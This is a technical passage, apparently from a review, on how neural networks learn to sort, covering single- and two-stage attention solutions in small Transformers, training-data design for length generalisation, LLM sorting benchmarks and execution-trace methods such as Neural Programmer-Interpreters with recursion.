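Gatmiry and colleagues found that training does not always converge this way in practice. Their Transformers had two layers with one attention head each, a feedforward block after each attention layer, and no position information. Each training list held 16 distinct integers, usually from 1 to 256, followed by a separator. Each run had 60,000 updates on fresh batches of 4,096 lists, or about 246 million lists in all. Accuracy reached 100% early, and the loss fell close to zero over the rest of the run.

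The researchers then switched off only the second attention layer in the trained networks. Depending on the seed, whole-list accuracy almost always either stayed at 100% or dropped to about zero. Switching off the first attention layer reduced accuracy to zero in every network. Gatmiry and colleagues call networks that work without the second attention layer single-stage and those that need it two-stage.

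In a single-stage network, the first layer gives most of its attention to the next larger number and some to the numbers after it. The output is often correct even when the largest share of attention goes to a wrong number. Gatmiry and colleagues think that attention selects a few candidates and that the feedforward blocks and the output layer choose among them.

Two-stage networks trained on lists of 16 numbers could sort lists of any length up to 256 almost perfectly. Single-stage networks got worse as lists grew, and only they failed on a shuffled run of consecutive integers, even at the training length of 16.

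At length 256, the list contains every integer from 1 to 256, so the correct output is always those numbers in ascending order, and a program that ignored the input would score 100%. The single-stage networks fail because they still search for the next number among close neighbours, which they do badly when every gap is 1.

Single-stage networks handle small gaps better when they are trained on longer lists. Those trained on 32 numbers got 89% of the items right in a run of 32 consecutive integers, and those trained on 64 got every item right in a run of 64. Two-stage networks trained on lists of 12 or more numbers made no errors on runs of consecutive integers.

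### A division of labour by gap

Gatmiry and colleagues propose two reasons why two-stage networks do better. One is that their layers specialise. The first attention layer deals mainly with small gaps and the second with larger ones, so part of the network can handle the rare small gaps.

Several measurements support this. As the gap to the next number grows, the first layer attends less to the input list and more to the separator and the numbers already written, neither of which can be the answer. With the second attention layer switched off, most two-stage networks could no longer sort whole lists but still found the next number every time when the gap was 1. A minority lost accuracy even at that gap.

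To test whether attending to a number causes the network to write it, the researchers forced one attention layer at a time to attend to a number they had chosen. For the first layer, they did this only on the path that bypasses the second attention layer. The intervention succeeded if the network then wrote the chosen number. They averaged the results over 23 two-stage networks with lists of 32 integers from 1 to 512.

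At a gap of 1, success varied widely between seeds, and in about 20% of cases either takeover was enough by itself. At a gap of 10, the takeover of the first layer was much less effective, and at 20 it almost never worked. The takeover of the second layer succeeded nearly every time at larger gaps.

However, the division of work between the layers doesn't depend on gap size alone. In one analysis without the second attention layer, accuracy at a gap of 1 was near chance when the current number was small, rose steeply around 150 and approached 100% only above about 250. It is unclear why the first layer is better with large numbers.

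### A hint that narrows the search

The second proposed reason is that the first layer gives the second an upper limit for its search. Suppose the current number is 250 and the next ones in sorted order are 253, 260 and 275. If the first layer attends mostly to 253 and 260, this doesn't identify the next number, but it means the second layer doesn't have to search much beyond 260. The second layer then only has to rank the numbers in a short interval, rather than score the whole range reliably.

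At ordinary gaps, the second layer attended most to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for the first layer. To test how the first layer influences the second, Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer to attend to a particular number while the current token was 250. The number that the second layer attended to most usually lay between 250 and that target. It rose with the target, but only to about 300, even when the target was much higher. When the researchers split the first layer's attention over several numbers, the second layer mostly followed the smallest of them, which is the useful one for sorting.

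They also traced how the hint passes between layers in 15 two-stage networks. In 13 of them, the second attention layer needed only the output of the first feedforward block. Removing all its other inputs lowered whole-list accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points.

The interventions are good evidence that the second layer uses the hint, but weaker evidence that the hint makes sorting long lists possible. The pattern breaks down when the target is very close to the current number, and on long lists nearly every next number is close. Gatmiry and colleagues limit the hint's role to intermediate gaps and lengths. On the longest lists, the first layer's ability to handle small gaps probably matters more.

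Attention spreads over more tokens on longer lists in both single-stage and two-stage networks, but the two-stage network starts with fewer, which fits both explanations. At the training length, about 1.5 tokens received more than 4% of the attention in each layer of a two-stage network, compared with 3.6 in the first layer of a single-stage network. On lists eight times as long, the first-layer counts were 3.1 for the two-stage network and 8.7 for the single-stage network.

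### Steering the choice with the initial weights

The random initial weights determine which solution a run reaches, so Gatmiry and colleagues varied the scale of these weights. They first drew the weights of both layers with a standard deviation of 0.01 and trained 100 seeds on lists of 16 integers from 1 to 128. Of these networks, 26% became two-stage. When they raised the scale of layer 2 to 0.013, all the networks became two-stage. When they instead raised only layer 1's scale, to 0.012, none did.

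A layer with larger initial weights also has larger gradients at the start, so it may learn first. If the first layer solves the task early, the error becomes small and the second layer gets little training signal to contribute. This explanation also fits the observation that the second layer of single-stage networks almost never attends to the number the network is about to write.

Steering does not guarantee a good network. Some networks with the largest second layer divided the work less clearly and did worse on long lists. The absolute scale of the initial weights also matters. Very small weights in both layers produced the two solutions about equally often, while very large ones produced almost only single-stage networks.

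Networks were also more likely to be two-stage when the task was harder. Nearly all were single-stage when the integers came from 1 to 64, and most were two-stage when they came from 1 to 512. Widening the vectors that represent each token had the opposite effect. With integers up to 256, every network was two-stage at a width of 32 and none was at 80. A wider network can probably tell neighbouring numbers apart more easily, so one layer is enough to sort the training lists correctly. Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, trained a Transformer by reinforcement learning to sort by swapping adjacent items. They also found that larger widths gave more faithful internal representations, although accuracy was already high at very small widths.

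### A second head also works

The failure on long lists is specific to single-stage networks with one head per layer. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, single-stage networks sorted long lists too, and two-layer networks did so at every width and initial scale they tried. Networks with one layer and two heads also sorted long lists, but those with one layer and one head did not.

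Sorting longer lists therefore seems to require more than one attention head, but the heads can be in the same layer or in successive layers, so two stages aren't necessary. The blocks of numbers that Urdshals and Urdshals found suggest that a second head could help by letting each head use a steeper slope over a smaller range. Nobody has yet tested whether this happens in the networks that sort long lists. If it does, it would also help to explain the good results of Zhou and colleagues, whose sorting networks had 16 heads per layer.

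Deeper Transformers gave similar results. Of 50 Transformers with four layers and equal initial scales, none could run on the first attention layer alone. When the researchers halved the initial scale of the later layers, 14 could, and those 14 failed on longer lists. The others succeeded, whether they needed two, three or four layers. But the researchers found no clear division by gap in the deeper networks, and the candidate sets didn't shrink from one layer to the next, so these networks may not use the same mechanisms as the two-layer ones.

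### Finding a minimum reverses the result

Gatmiry and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to return only the minimum of 16 integers from 1 to 4,096, with repeats allowed. Both solutions appeared again, but this time the single-stage networks did better on longer lists. This may be surprising, because the two-stage solution was better at sorting, and selection sort begins by finding the smallest item.

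Two-stage networks have trouble when many numbers lie close to the minimum. Single-stage networks do better on these inputs but worse on some lists that contain repeats. Suppose the minimum has an attention score of a₁ and each of n copies of the second-smallest number has a score of a₂. The minimum gets more attention than all the copies combined only if exp(a₁) > n·exp(a₂), so a₁ − a₂ must exceed log n, which is about 3 for 20 copies.

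As lists grow, crowding becomes the more important problem. Going from 16 to 128 numbers reduces the average distance between neighbours from about 240 to about 32, which affects almost every list. Even among 128 numbers, a given number has a duplicate only about 3% of the time. The weakness of the two-stage networks therefore harms their performance more, whereas in sorting the growing number of small gaps exposes the weakness of the single-stage networks.

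A third task was to make change by repeatedly taking the largest coin that fits. Networks that relied more on the second layer again tended to do better on larger sets of coins, but the solutions formed a continuous range instead of two groups.

These results count against the common idea that simpler solutions generalise better. Solutions that use less of the network do worse on long lists when sorting with one head per layer, but better when finding a minimum. How well a learned procedure generalises depends on which inputs it handles badly and whether those inputs become common in the test.

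These results also complicate the view that Transformers learn short programs. The one-line RASP-L program for sorting needs a single attention operation, yet the networks that rely on a single attention head are the ones that fail. The program compares symbols exactly, whereas a network has to learn their order and represent it with scores of limited precision. The length of the program does not indicate how precise those scores must be. The training lists were all the same length, so they lacked one kind of variety that the conjecture requires, but the two-stage networks succeeded with the same data.

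In *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, Awasthi and Gupta (2023) had earlier probed a two-layer sorting Transformer. They found that the next larger number emerged after the second attention layer and that the last feedforward block cleaned up the result. Gatmiry and colleagues consider this similar to their own two-stage solution.

### Language models without code

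Large language models sort using the same kind of append-only memory, but they have position information, many layers and many heads. They have also learned about numbers and alphabets from their training on text. In *SortBench*, Herbold (2025) tested seven of them with a plain instruction to sort a list and no examples. The lists had 2 to 256 items and included integers, decimals, English words and random strings. The table shows four of the models, all now old.

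| Model | Order | Faithfulness to the input | Valid format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.990 | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
| GPT-4o | 0.940 | 0.937 | 0.969 | 0.914 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.962 | 0.891 | 0.875 | 0.819 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 0.887 | 0.677 | 0.638 | 0.524 |

These scores are much more lenient than whole-list accuracy. The total for a list is the average of the first two scores, multiplied by the third. A model that returned a random list unchanged would get about 0.5 for order and 1 for faithfulness, totaling 0.75. A model that dropped 9% of the items and sorted the rest perfectly would score about 0.98, the same as o3-mini. Longer lists count for more, and those with 256 items make up half of the result.

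The errors differ from those of the small Transformers. On long lists, the models most often lost items or added new ones, especially when each item took up many tokens. They could usually tell which item came first, and GPT-4o handled decimals from a very narrow range well. Repeated items also caused little trouble. GPT-4o scored 0.998 on control tasks in which lists were either already sorted or contained every item twice.

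Two of the models reasoned in text before answering, which helped one and hurt the other. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes copied out the list repeatedly, risking the loss of an item each time, or looked for a formula behind the numbers. Its longest reasoning tended to end in output that Herbold could not read as a list. When asked to sort number words alphabetically, o3-mini often converted them to integers and sorted those instead.

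Later models do better on some ordering tasks. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no mistakes ordering events chronologically when it could reason first, and that GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort made almost none when ordering US presidents. These tasks rely on remembered dates, and the number of presidents keeps the lists fairly short.

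Sorting by an unfamiliar order is a better test of the procedure itself. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (November 2026) tested five models on letter puzzles in a scrambled alphabet, including one type that involved sorting. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 30% of the sorting puzzles right, its worst result on any type. GPT-5.4, at its high reasoning setting, got at least 93% right on every type. The puzzles use short strings, so they test whether a model can apply a new comparator but provide little evidence about sorting long lists.

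Long inputs remain a separate source of error. *SepSeq* (2026) tested language models on ten tasks with long sequences of numbers and found an average accuracy of 51.6%. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered accuracy to 49.0%, while restructuring the input without retraining raised it to 69.9%. This suggests that the errors came more from losing track of the numbers than from faulty reasoning about them.

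Dividing the work among several models adds another difficulty. In *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had groups of language-model agents sort together and found that a group could get the wrong result even when its individual agents reasoned soundly.

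## Designing training data that teaches retrieval in order

In input-output training, the experimenter chooses how long the lists are, how close together the keys lie, how often keys repeat, and what the network has to return, but can't tell the network how to find the next item. These choices determine which shortcuts work during training. If 207 and 208 seldom occur in the same list, for example, confusing them adds very little to the training loss.

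### One length, many lengths or a curriculum

The simplest choice is to train on lists of a single length. Gatmiry and colleagues varied this length from 4 to 64, using integers from 1 to 256 and 50 seeds per length. At training lengths of 16 and above, every two-stage network, meaning one that needs both of its attention layers, sorted lists of up to 256 items almost perfectly. At shorter training lengths, results varied between seeds and no network generalised perfectly.

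The researchers suspect that short lists contain too few small gaps, but these gaps are rare only as a share of the training signal. When lists hold four integers from 1 to 256, about one list in 21 has a gap of 1. Over 60,000 updates with 4,096 lists each, every pair of consecutive integers would appear about 45,000 times. However, only about 1% of predictions involve such a pair, so a network can reach a low loss without handling them reliably.

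Training on several lengths stops a network from relying on one length, but the proportion of each length also matters. Awasthi and Gupta drew 80% of their lists from lengths 2 to 5 and the rest from lengths 6 to 20, to imitate internet data, where most examples are short. The lists contained numbers from 1 to 100, with repeats allowed. Their two-layer Transformers learned to sort perfectly at these lengths. Enlarging the training set from 1 million to 160 million lists raised whole-list accuracy at 50 items from 64% to nearly 90%, but accuracy at 100 items stayed below 1%, and using up to 12 layers did not improve it.

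Adding a few long lists may not solve the problem either. Awasthi and Gupta cite earlier work on arithmetic in which a few training examples of length n helped the network at that length, but it could still fail completely at n + 1.

A curriculum starts with easy examples and moves on to harder ones. *Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory* describes a doubling schedule for the tree memory:

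1. Start with a tree of n leaves, where n is a power of two, and draw list lengths evenly from 1 to n.
2. Train until the error falls below a threshold.
3. Switch to a tree of 2n leaves and draw lengths evenly from 1 to 2n.
4. Repeat until the tree has 32 leaves.

This network learns to search by trying random left and right turns, which is much easier in a small tree. The stages below assume that the schedule starts with two leaves and that the network makes one search per output.

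| Leaves | List lengths | Turns for a full list | Possible sequences of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1–2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1–4 | 8 | 256 |
| 8 | 1–8 | 24 | 17 million |
| 16 | 1–16 | 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 32 | 1–32 | 160 | 1.5 × 10^48 |

When the keys are all different, only one sequence of turns retrieves a full list in the right order. Random turns find it once in 256 attempts with four leaves, and practically never with 32. But the network uses the same learned functions at every node, so each time the number of leaves doubles, it can reuse what it has learned and only has to extend it by one level. Half of the new lists still have the old lengths, so the network keeps practicing on them.

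The curriculum isn't enough by itself. Andrychowicz and Kurach trained their two LSTM baselines on the same schedule, and both got every longer list wrong. They did not compare tree networks trained with and without the schedule, so the schedule's contribution is unknown. They suggest training on several tree sizes at once with shared weights, but did not try it. Their practice of ending every target with a special symbol, which meant the network had to learn when to stop, is easy to copy.

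### How close the keys should be

Andrychowicz and Kurach placed the keys for merging on a grid with spacing 1/300. This makes training easier but removes the difficulty of telling apart nearly equal keys, which are common in random lists. If keys are drawn at random from the continuous range between 0 and 1, 56% of lists of 16 contain a pair closer than 1/300, as do 97% of lists of 32.

A test on the same grid cannot show how the network would handle these pairs. It also cannot show whether the network compares numbers or has learned the 300 possible keys one by one. It would help to test with every key shifted by 1/600, which keeps the spacing but produces values that never occurred in training, and with a grid with a spacing of 1/600, which shows whether the network can make finer distinctions.

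Models can also confuse close values when the inputs are whole numbers. Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Execution Engines*, trained Transformers on lists of up to eight integers from 0 to 255 and found that most errors were numbers that were slightly off. They therefore made 40% of their test lists from numbers close in value. On these mixed tests, a standard Transformer got 93.1% of the items right at length 8. Writing the input numbers in binary raised this to 96.7%, and several other changes to the architecture raised it to 99.0%.

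One example is a shuffled list of the numbers from 125 to 132. The standard Transformer returned 125 to 130 correctly, skipped 131, wrote 132 and stopped. For the numbers from 237 to 244, it returned 237 twice and left out 239 and 241.

Yan and colleagues later used this finding to design training data for two graph algorithms that repeatedly pick the smallest number. The numbers were very close together in half of the shortest-path examples and a fifth of the minimum-spanning-tree examples. The team did not test this mix on sorting.

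The range of the keys also matters. For lists of 16, going from 64 possible integers to 512 lowers the share of gaps equal to 1 from 25% to 3%. In the experiments of Gatmiry and colleagues, the smaller range almost always produced single-stage networks, the type that fails on long lists, even though its many small gaps might be expected to produce the networks that handle long lists best. Narrowing the range also reduces the number of symbols that the network has to distinguish, so it is not the same as adding close keys to a wide range.

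Making all the gaps small is risky too. When Urdshals and Urdshals trained a network only on lists of closely spaced keys, its loss on ordinary lists rose as training went on. Further training on ordinary lists did not change how its two attention heads divided the work, although a network trained first on ordinary lists did reorganise its heads when it later trained on closely spaced keys. A curriculum that begins with only closely spaced keys could therefore have a lasting effect on the network.

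The variety of the gaps also affected how the networks used their two heads. Among datasets with similar mean gaps, networks trained on nearly uniform gaps hardly used one of the heads, while in networks trained on the most varied gaps, the heads covered different ranges of numbers. To control this variety, Urdshals and Urdshals built some lists by drawing nine gaps from an allowed range, adding them up one by one to get ten numbers, and shifting the list to a random place in the range of possible numbers.

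### *Order Matters*

The input order of a list has no effect on its sorted version, but it can affect learning. A list of 16 different items has about 2 × 10^13 possible orders, so the training data cannot include them all. The blog post *Learning to Sort with a Neural Network* makes this point and recommends instead designing the network so that input order does not affect its output.

Vinyals and colleagues had done this in 2015 with a network that works in three stages:

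1. **Read.** A small network turns each number into a vector, independently of the others, and stores it in memory.
2. **Process.** An LSTM that receives no other input reads the memory by soft attention a fixed number of times, updating its state after each read. A soft read is a weighted sum over all items, so shuffling the items doesn't change it.
3. **Write.** A second LSTM starts from the resulting state and points to the items one by one. In some versions it takes a "glimpse" before each choice, which is one more soft read of the memory.

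The comparison model was a pointer network in which an LSTM reads the numbers one at a time in order of arrival. Each list contained 5, 10 or 15 random numbers between 0 and 1. The table gives whole-list accuracy after 10,000 training iterations.

| Numbers | Glimpse | Pointer network | 0 processing steps | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no | 81% | 65% | 84% | 88% | 90% |
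| 5 | yes | 90% | 84% | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| 10 | no | 8% | 7% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | yes | 28% | 30% | 44% | 57% | 50% |
| 15 | no | 0% | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 15 | yes | 4% | 2% | 5% | 4% | 10% |

On lists of five and ten, one processing step was enough to beat the pointer network, and more steps mostly helped. The exceptions, such as the fall from 57% to 50%, may be due to chance, since the table has only one result per setting.

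Glimpses helped more than processing steps on lists of ten. With ten processing steps, adding a glimpse raised accuracy from 19% to 50%. This makes sense because sorting consists of retrieving items in order. All the processing steps happen before the first output, so their results have to fit into one fixed-size state. With glimpses, the network can read the list again before each output.

The version with neither processing steps nor glimpses sorted 65% of lists of five, while random guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts. Vinyals and colleagues describe this version as pointing "blindly", but its pointing step compares the network's query with every item, which seems to be enough to sort many short lists.

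Results from other tasks also suggest that input order matters for networks that read in sequence. Reversing the English sentence improved translation into French by 5 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. When a network had to find the outline of a set of points, sorting the points by angle raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. For a sorting network, a helpful input order would already be partly sorted, which would remove some of what the network is supposed to learn.

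Output order made a large difference when Vinyals and colleagues trained networks to sort numbers. A network could return the items with their ranks attached, so that any output order would be correct. Five items then have 120 correct outputs, and 15 items have about 1.3 trillion. If the training data uses all of these orders equally often, a perfectly trained network has to give each one the same probability. Networks trained on arbitrary orders never performed as well as those trained on a fixed order, even with five numbers.

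A fixed order doesn't have to be ascending. "Order Matters: Sequence to Sequence for Sets" points out that a network might do better by returning the median first, as in a divide-and-conquer algorithm. The paper also describes a way to let the network choose the order. The network trains on all orders equally for 1,000 steps, then samples an order for each example, favouring those to which it already gives a high probability. Without the first phase, the network settled on whichever order its initial weights favoured. The method found good orders for five-word sequences, but the paper doesn't test it on sorting.

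### Streams of insertions and removals

When a training example is a list followed by its sorted version, the network can store every item before it retrieves any. A stream of operations mixes storage and retrieval. PUSH adds an item with a priority, and POP removes and returns the item with the highest priority. After PUSH 4, PUSH 9, POP, PUSH 6, POP, POP, the correct outputs are 9, 6 and 4.

Andrychowicz and Kurach used such streams to train the tree memory as a priority queue. In a stream of n operations, operation t was a POP with probability t/n and otherwise a PUSH. Early operations are therefore mostly PUSHes, later ones are mostly POPs, and the last is always a POP. Ignoring POPs from an empty memory, the expected number of stored items after t operations is t − t(t + 1)/n. For n = 32, this number peaks at about 7.5 halfway through the stream.

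So the network learns to retrieve the top item from a changing collection that is usually small. Even in the longer test, with 128 operations and 128 leaves, the memory holds only about 32 items at its fullest. Pure sorting, with 16 insertions followed by 16 removals, occurs about once in 18,500 training streams. An experimenter who wants a priority queue that can also sort long lists should add streams of this kind and test the network on them separately.

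### Training for fast answers instead of sorted lists

Networks can also learn to put items in order without sorted lists as training targets. In *Discovering Data Structures*, Salemohamed, Charlin and colleagues (2024) trained two networks together to find the stored number closest to a query, with that number as the target. The first network arranges the numbers before the query arrives. The second receives the query and may look at only a few positions, choosing each one based on what it has found so far.

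The arrangement matters because the second network can look at only seven of the 100 numbers. It needs an arrangement that lets it rule out many positions at once. Binary search on a sorted list does this by halving the range with each look-up.

The trained network did learn to store numbers in sorted order. Given 100 random numbers between −1 and 1, it put 99.5% of them in their correct sorted position, averaged over many lists. That is an average of 0.5 misplaced numbers per list. Since an incorrectly sorted list has at least two misplaced numbers, at least 75% of the lists must have been sorted perfectly. When the researchers left the first network untrained, only about 9% of the numbers were in the right position.

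The second network then found answers faster than binary search, because it learned to start near the query's likely position. On harder data, where a query's value gave no clue to its position, it learned something close to binary search, though this test used only 15 numbers and three look-ups.

However, the networks were given a sorting function and did not have to invent an algorithm. The first network gives each number a score, and the function, which is smoothed so that gradients can pass through it, arranges the numbers by score. For plain numbers, the score could be the number itself. The network learned to store items in order of size, but the built-in function does all the comparing and moving.

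In a harder experiment, Salemohamed and colleagues replaced the numbers with pictures of handwritten three-digit numbers, so the network had to work out a suitable score from the pixels. It again arranged the pictures in numerical order, and the search found the right answer 97.7% of the time. Such indirect targets could be useful when nobody can write down the keys, but the experiments do not test whether a network can retrieve a whole list in order.

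### Hints about the next item

Awasthi and Gupta kept the sorted list as the target and added an easier task. In this successor task, the network receives a list and one of its items and must return the item that follows it in sorted order. For the list 5, 3, 1, 4, 2 and the item 4, the answer is 5. Updates alternated between the two tasks, which shared the whole network except the output layer.

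Ordinary sorting already requires the network to find the next item at every step, since after writing 4 it has to write 5. The successor task, however, gives the network only the list and the current item, which may discourage it from relying on the numbers it wrote earlier.

With 160 million training examples, the hint raised whole-list accuracy from less than 1% to 52.4% on lists of 100 items, five times the longest training length. Awasthi and Gupta then changed 10% of the training lists to include more repeats, and accuracy reached 92.6%. Without the hint, accuracy stayed close to zero even with the extra repeats.

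To add extra repeats, a list of length n is made by picking n/2 different numbers and then drawing n times from them with replacement. Counting the numbers that occur at least four times suggests why this helps. A random list of 100 numbers from 1 to 100 has about 1.8 such numbers on average. In ordinary training lists of length 20, the longest used, one turns up only about once in 235 lists. A list of 20 made the new way has 1.3 on average, which is close to the figure for the long test lists.

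Two other hints were less useful than the successor task, though both seem relevant to handling duplicates. Training the network to identify which of two repeated numbers occurred less often made length generalisation worse than giving no hint, and training it to complete a run of identical numbers helped only slightly. Training on all three hints together gave mixed or negative results. Awasthi and Gupta think the successor task works because it matches the way the network already sorts, by finding the smallest item and then each next one.

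A change to the network also improved the results. Multiplying its attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length raised accuracy at 100 items to 45.2% without hints.

### Learning from the network's own longer answers

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, extended the curriculum beyond the lengths for which they supplied answers. For addition with the digits in reverse order, training went as follows:

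1. Train on 2 million correct examples with up to 16 digits.
2. Let the network answer 50,000 problems that are one digit longer.
3. Continue training on the old examples and these new answers, drawing half of the data from the newest set.
4. Repeat with problems one digit longer.

The network reached nearly perfect accuracy at 100 digits. The same method extended copying and reversing from strings of 10 digits to more than 120. The method depends on the network usually being right on problems slightly longer than those it has trained on. When the network is wrong too often, it trains on its own errors and makes more of them in the next round, and its accuracy eventually collapses.

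This happened with addition in the ordinary digit order. Many of the wrong answers were too short, so Lee and colleagues discarded unusually short answers. The network then stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits. For multiplication, they trained five networks and kept only answers on which at least four agreed. For five-digit by six-digit problems, this raised the share of correct answers in the new data from 31% to 93.3%.

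They did not test sorting. It would suit the method in one respect, because a program can check exactly whether an output is in order and contains the right items. But a program can also produce the correct answer, so long examples are not scarce. Sorting would mainly test how far a network can extend a procedure without help.

If a network fails mostly on lists with close keys, a filter that keeps only correct outputs will remove many of these lists, and the next round will contain even fewer of the examples it needs most. The experimenter would have to keep the mix of gaps between keys constant, for instance by generating more lists with close keys until enough of them pass.

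### A proposed recipe

The findings above suggest that training only on short lists could prepare a network for long ones if some of the short lists have the close spacing and repeated values of long lists. Nobody appears to have tested the full recipe proposed below. It assumes integers from 1 to 256 and lists of up to 16 items.

| Share of lists | How to build a list of K items | Example with K = 8 |
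|---|---|---|
| 50% | Draw K different integers from the full range | 141, 23, 208, 77, 250, 112, 9, 186 |
| 20% | Draw K different integers from a random block of 2K | 103, 97, 110, 98, 104, 101, 109, 106 |
| 20% | Pick K/2 different integers, then draw K times from these, with repeats | 90, 31, 90, 200, 91, 90, 31, 90 |
| 10% | Leave a random stretch of 128 integers empty and draw K different integers from both sides of it | 12, 201, 45, 230, 60, 189, 33, 214 |

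The dense lists in the second row are spaced like a list of 128 drawn from the full range, and half of their gaps are 1. The third row is Awasthi and Gupta's recipe. The last row is meant to prevent the weakness that Gatmiry and colleagues found in networks trained mostly on small gaps. Only about one in 7,200 ordinary lists of 16 has an empty stretch of 128 integers between two keys.

For lists of 16 items, about 15% of the gaps in the whole mixture are 1 and 12% are ties, compared with 6% and none in ordinary lists without repeats. The exact shares are guesses. Close examples made up 20% and 50% of Yan and colleagues' graph data, and lists with extra repeats made up 10% of Awasthi and Gupta's lists.

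List lengths can follow the doubling schedule, from 2–4 to 2–8 and then 2–16. Training should include all four kinds of list from the start, since the networks of Urdshals and Urdshals had trouble reorganising after training on close keys alone. For a Transformer, every second update could use the successor task. If the keys have values attached, repeated keys should have different values, and the target should keep those values in the order they arrived.

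A Transformer with a single attention layer and no position information cannot sort the repeats, so an experimenter using one would have to leave out the third row.

A fair test would train networks from the same seeds for the same number of updates on ordinary lists, on the full mixture, and on versions of the mixture that each leave out one row. Dense lists would no longer test generalisation, because the network has trained on them. A shuffled run of 16 consecutive integers would still be new, since a dense list of that length produces one only about once in 35 million draws. If a network sorts these runs but still fails on lists of 128, close spacing can't be the only reason it fails on long lists.

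## Teaching the steps of an algorithm instead of only the answers

Even with well-chosen lists, a network trained only on inputs and outputs has to work out every sorting step itself. Researchers can make this easier by training the network on execution traces, which record the steps of a known algorithm, or by giving it ready-made operations such as comparing or swapping two items. Most of the systems that sort the longest lists use both methods.

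A trace, which records each step of an algorithm, gives the network much more guidance than the answer alone. The sorted version of a 20-item list provides 20 targets, and an error in one of them doesn't show which earlier step went wrong. A trace of bubble sort on the same list contains 380 comparisons, each with its own target. The drawback is that the researcher must already know an algorithm, and the network is unlikely to find a different one.

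### Bubble sort as a set of small programs

In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Scott Reed and Nando de Freitas trained a network to run bubble sort. They divided the algorithm's repeated sweeps into small programs that call one another:

- BUBBLESORT calls BUBBLE and then RESET, once for each sweep.
- BUBBLE makes one sweep from left to right, calling BSTEP for each pair of neighbours.
- BSTEP calls COMPSWAP, which swaps the pair if necessary, and RSHIFT, which moves both pointers one place to the right.
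- RESET calls LSHIFT until both pointers are back at the start.
- ACT swaps two items or moves a pointer. It is the only program that changes anything outside the network.

A single LSTM, called the core, runs all of these programs. A separate program memory stores two vectors for each program: one that tells the core which program it is running, and a code for looking the program up. Each step works as follows:

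1. The core receives the digits at the two pointers, the vector of the current program, any arguments passed to that program, and its own previous state.
2. It outputs the probability that the current program has finished, a look-up code for the next program, and arguments for that program, such as which pointer to move.
3. If the probability is above 0.5, the current program ends, and the program that called it resumes with its saved state.
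4. Otherwise, the system finds the program whose code matches best and starts it with a blank state.

For the list 9, 2, 5, the trained network produced these sweeps:

| Sweep | First pair | Second pair | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 and 2, swap | 9 and 5, swap | 2, 5, 9 |
| 2 | 2 and 5, leave | 5 and 9, leave | 2, 5, 9 |
| 3 | 2 and 5, leave | 5 and 9, leave | 2, 5, 9 |

The list is in order after one sweep, but this version of bubble sort makes as many sweeps as there are items. A third pointer counts the sweeps by moving one place after each one, and the environment signals when a pointer reaches either end of the list. The network has to learn when to swap, when a sweep is over and when to stop. It also has to learn the order of the digits, because it receives them as ten unrelated symbols.

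Reed and de Freitas trained the network on 64 step-by-step traces for each list length from 2 to 20, or 1,216 in all. It could sort lists of up to about 60 items. From about that length, its sweeps through the list began to take the wrong number of steps, so the limit seems to come from miscounting. An ordinary LSTM with the same number of layers and units, trained on 1,216 examples that didn't show the steps, failed on lists longer than 25 items.

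When all the lists had 20 items, the network sorted almost perfectly after training on eight traces. The LSTM needed 64 examples before it began to learn and more than 250 to sort well. Each trace contains many swaps, though, because bubble sort swaps every pair of items that starts in the wrong order exactly once. Eight lists of 20 random digits include each of the 45 possible swaps, such as 9 with 2, about 15 times on average.

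The division into programs also saves computer memory. A full trace grows with the square of the list's length, but the researchers could train each program on its own part of the trace, which grows only in proportion to the length. They later added two programs by freezing the core and training only the new programs' vectors. Together, the two programs find the largest item by calling BUBBLESORT and moving the pointers to the end of the list. The system learned this perfectly and still sorted as well as before.

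### How recursion makes a proof possible

During a sweep, BUBBLE calls BSTEP once for every pair of neighbours, and its own state carries over from one call to the next. In training, it makes at most 19 of these calls in a row. On a list of 60 items it must make 59, so if its decision to stop depends even slightly on the number of calls so far, the sweep can end in the wrong place.

Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, removed this dependence by changing the traces. BSTEP now handles one pair, moves the pointers and then calls itself for the next pair. Each call starts with a blank state, so the core never has to carry information along a whole sweep. LSHIFT and BUBBLESORT call themselves in the same way. They also wrote traces for quicksort, which sorts both sides by the same method after each split.

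The table gives whole-list accuracy on 30 random lists per length.

| Algorithm and training data | Test length | Without recursion | With recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort, 100 traces of at most 2 items | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| | 3 | 6.7% | 100% |
| | 8 | 0% | 100% |
| | 90 | 0% | 100% |
| Quicksort, 4 traces of 5 items | 7 | 100% | 100% |
| | 11 | 73.3% | 100% |
| | 20 | 30% | 100% |
| | 70 | 0% | 100% |

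All three recursive calls were necessary for bubble sort. When only BUBBLESORT called itself, accuracy was 23% at three items and 0% at eight. The ordinary bubble-sort network did much worse here than in the original work, but it had trained on lists of at most two items instead of 20. The quicksort results are a better comparison because the ordinary network generalised a little before it failed.

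Thirty lists without an error still leave room for a true error rate of up to about 10%. Cai and colleagues therefore went beyond testing and proved that some of their networks sort every list. The proof takes four steps:

1. Write a correct reference program P.
2. Work out the set V of all sequences of inputs that can occur within a single call of any of its subprograms.
3. Find lists that together produce every sequence in V.
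4. Run the trained network M on these lists and check that M(i) = P(i) for every i in V, meaning that the network takes the same next step as the program.

Checking the sequences in V is enough because the network starts every call with a blank state, so its next step depends only on what it has received during that call. If it is correct for every sequence in V, it is correct in every call, and a longer list only adds more calls. Without recursion, the sequences would get longer as the list did, and V would be infinite.

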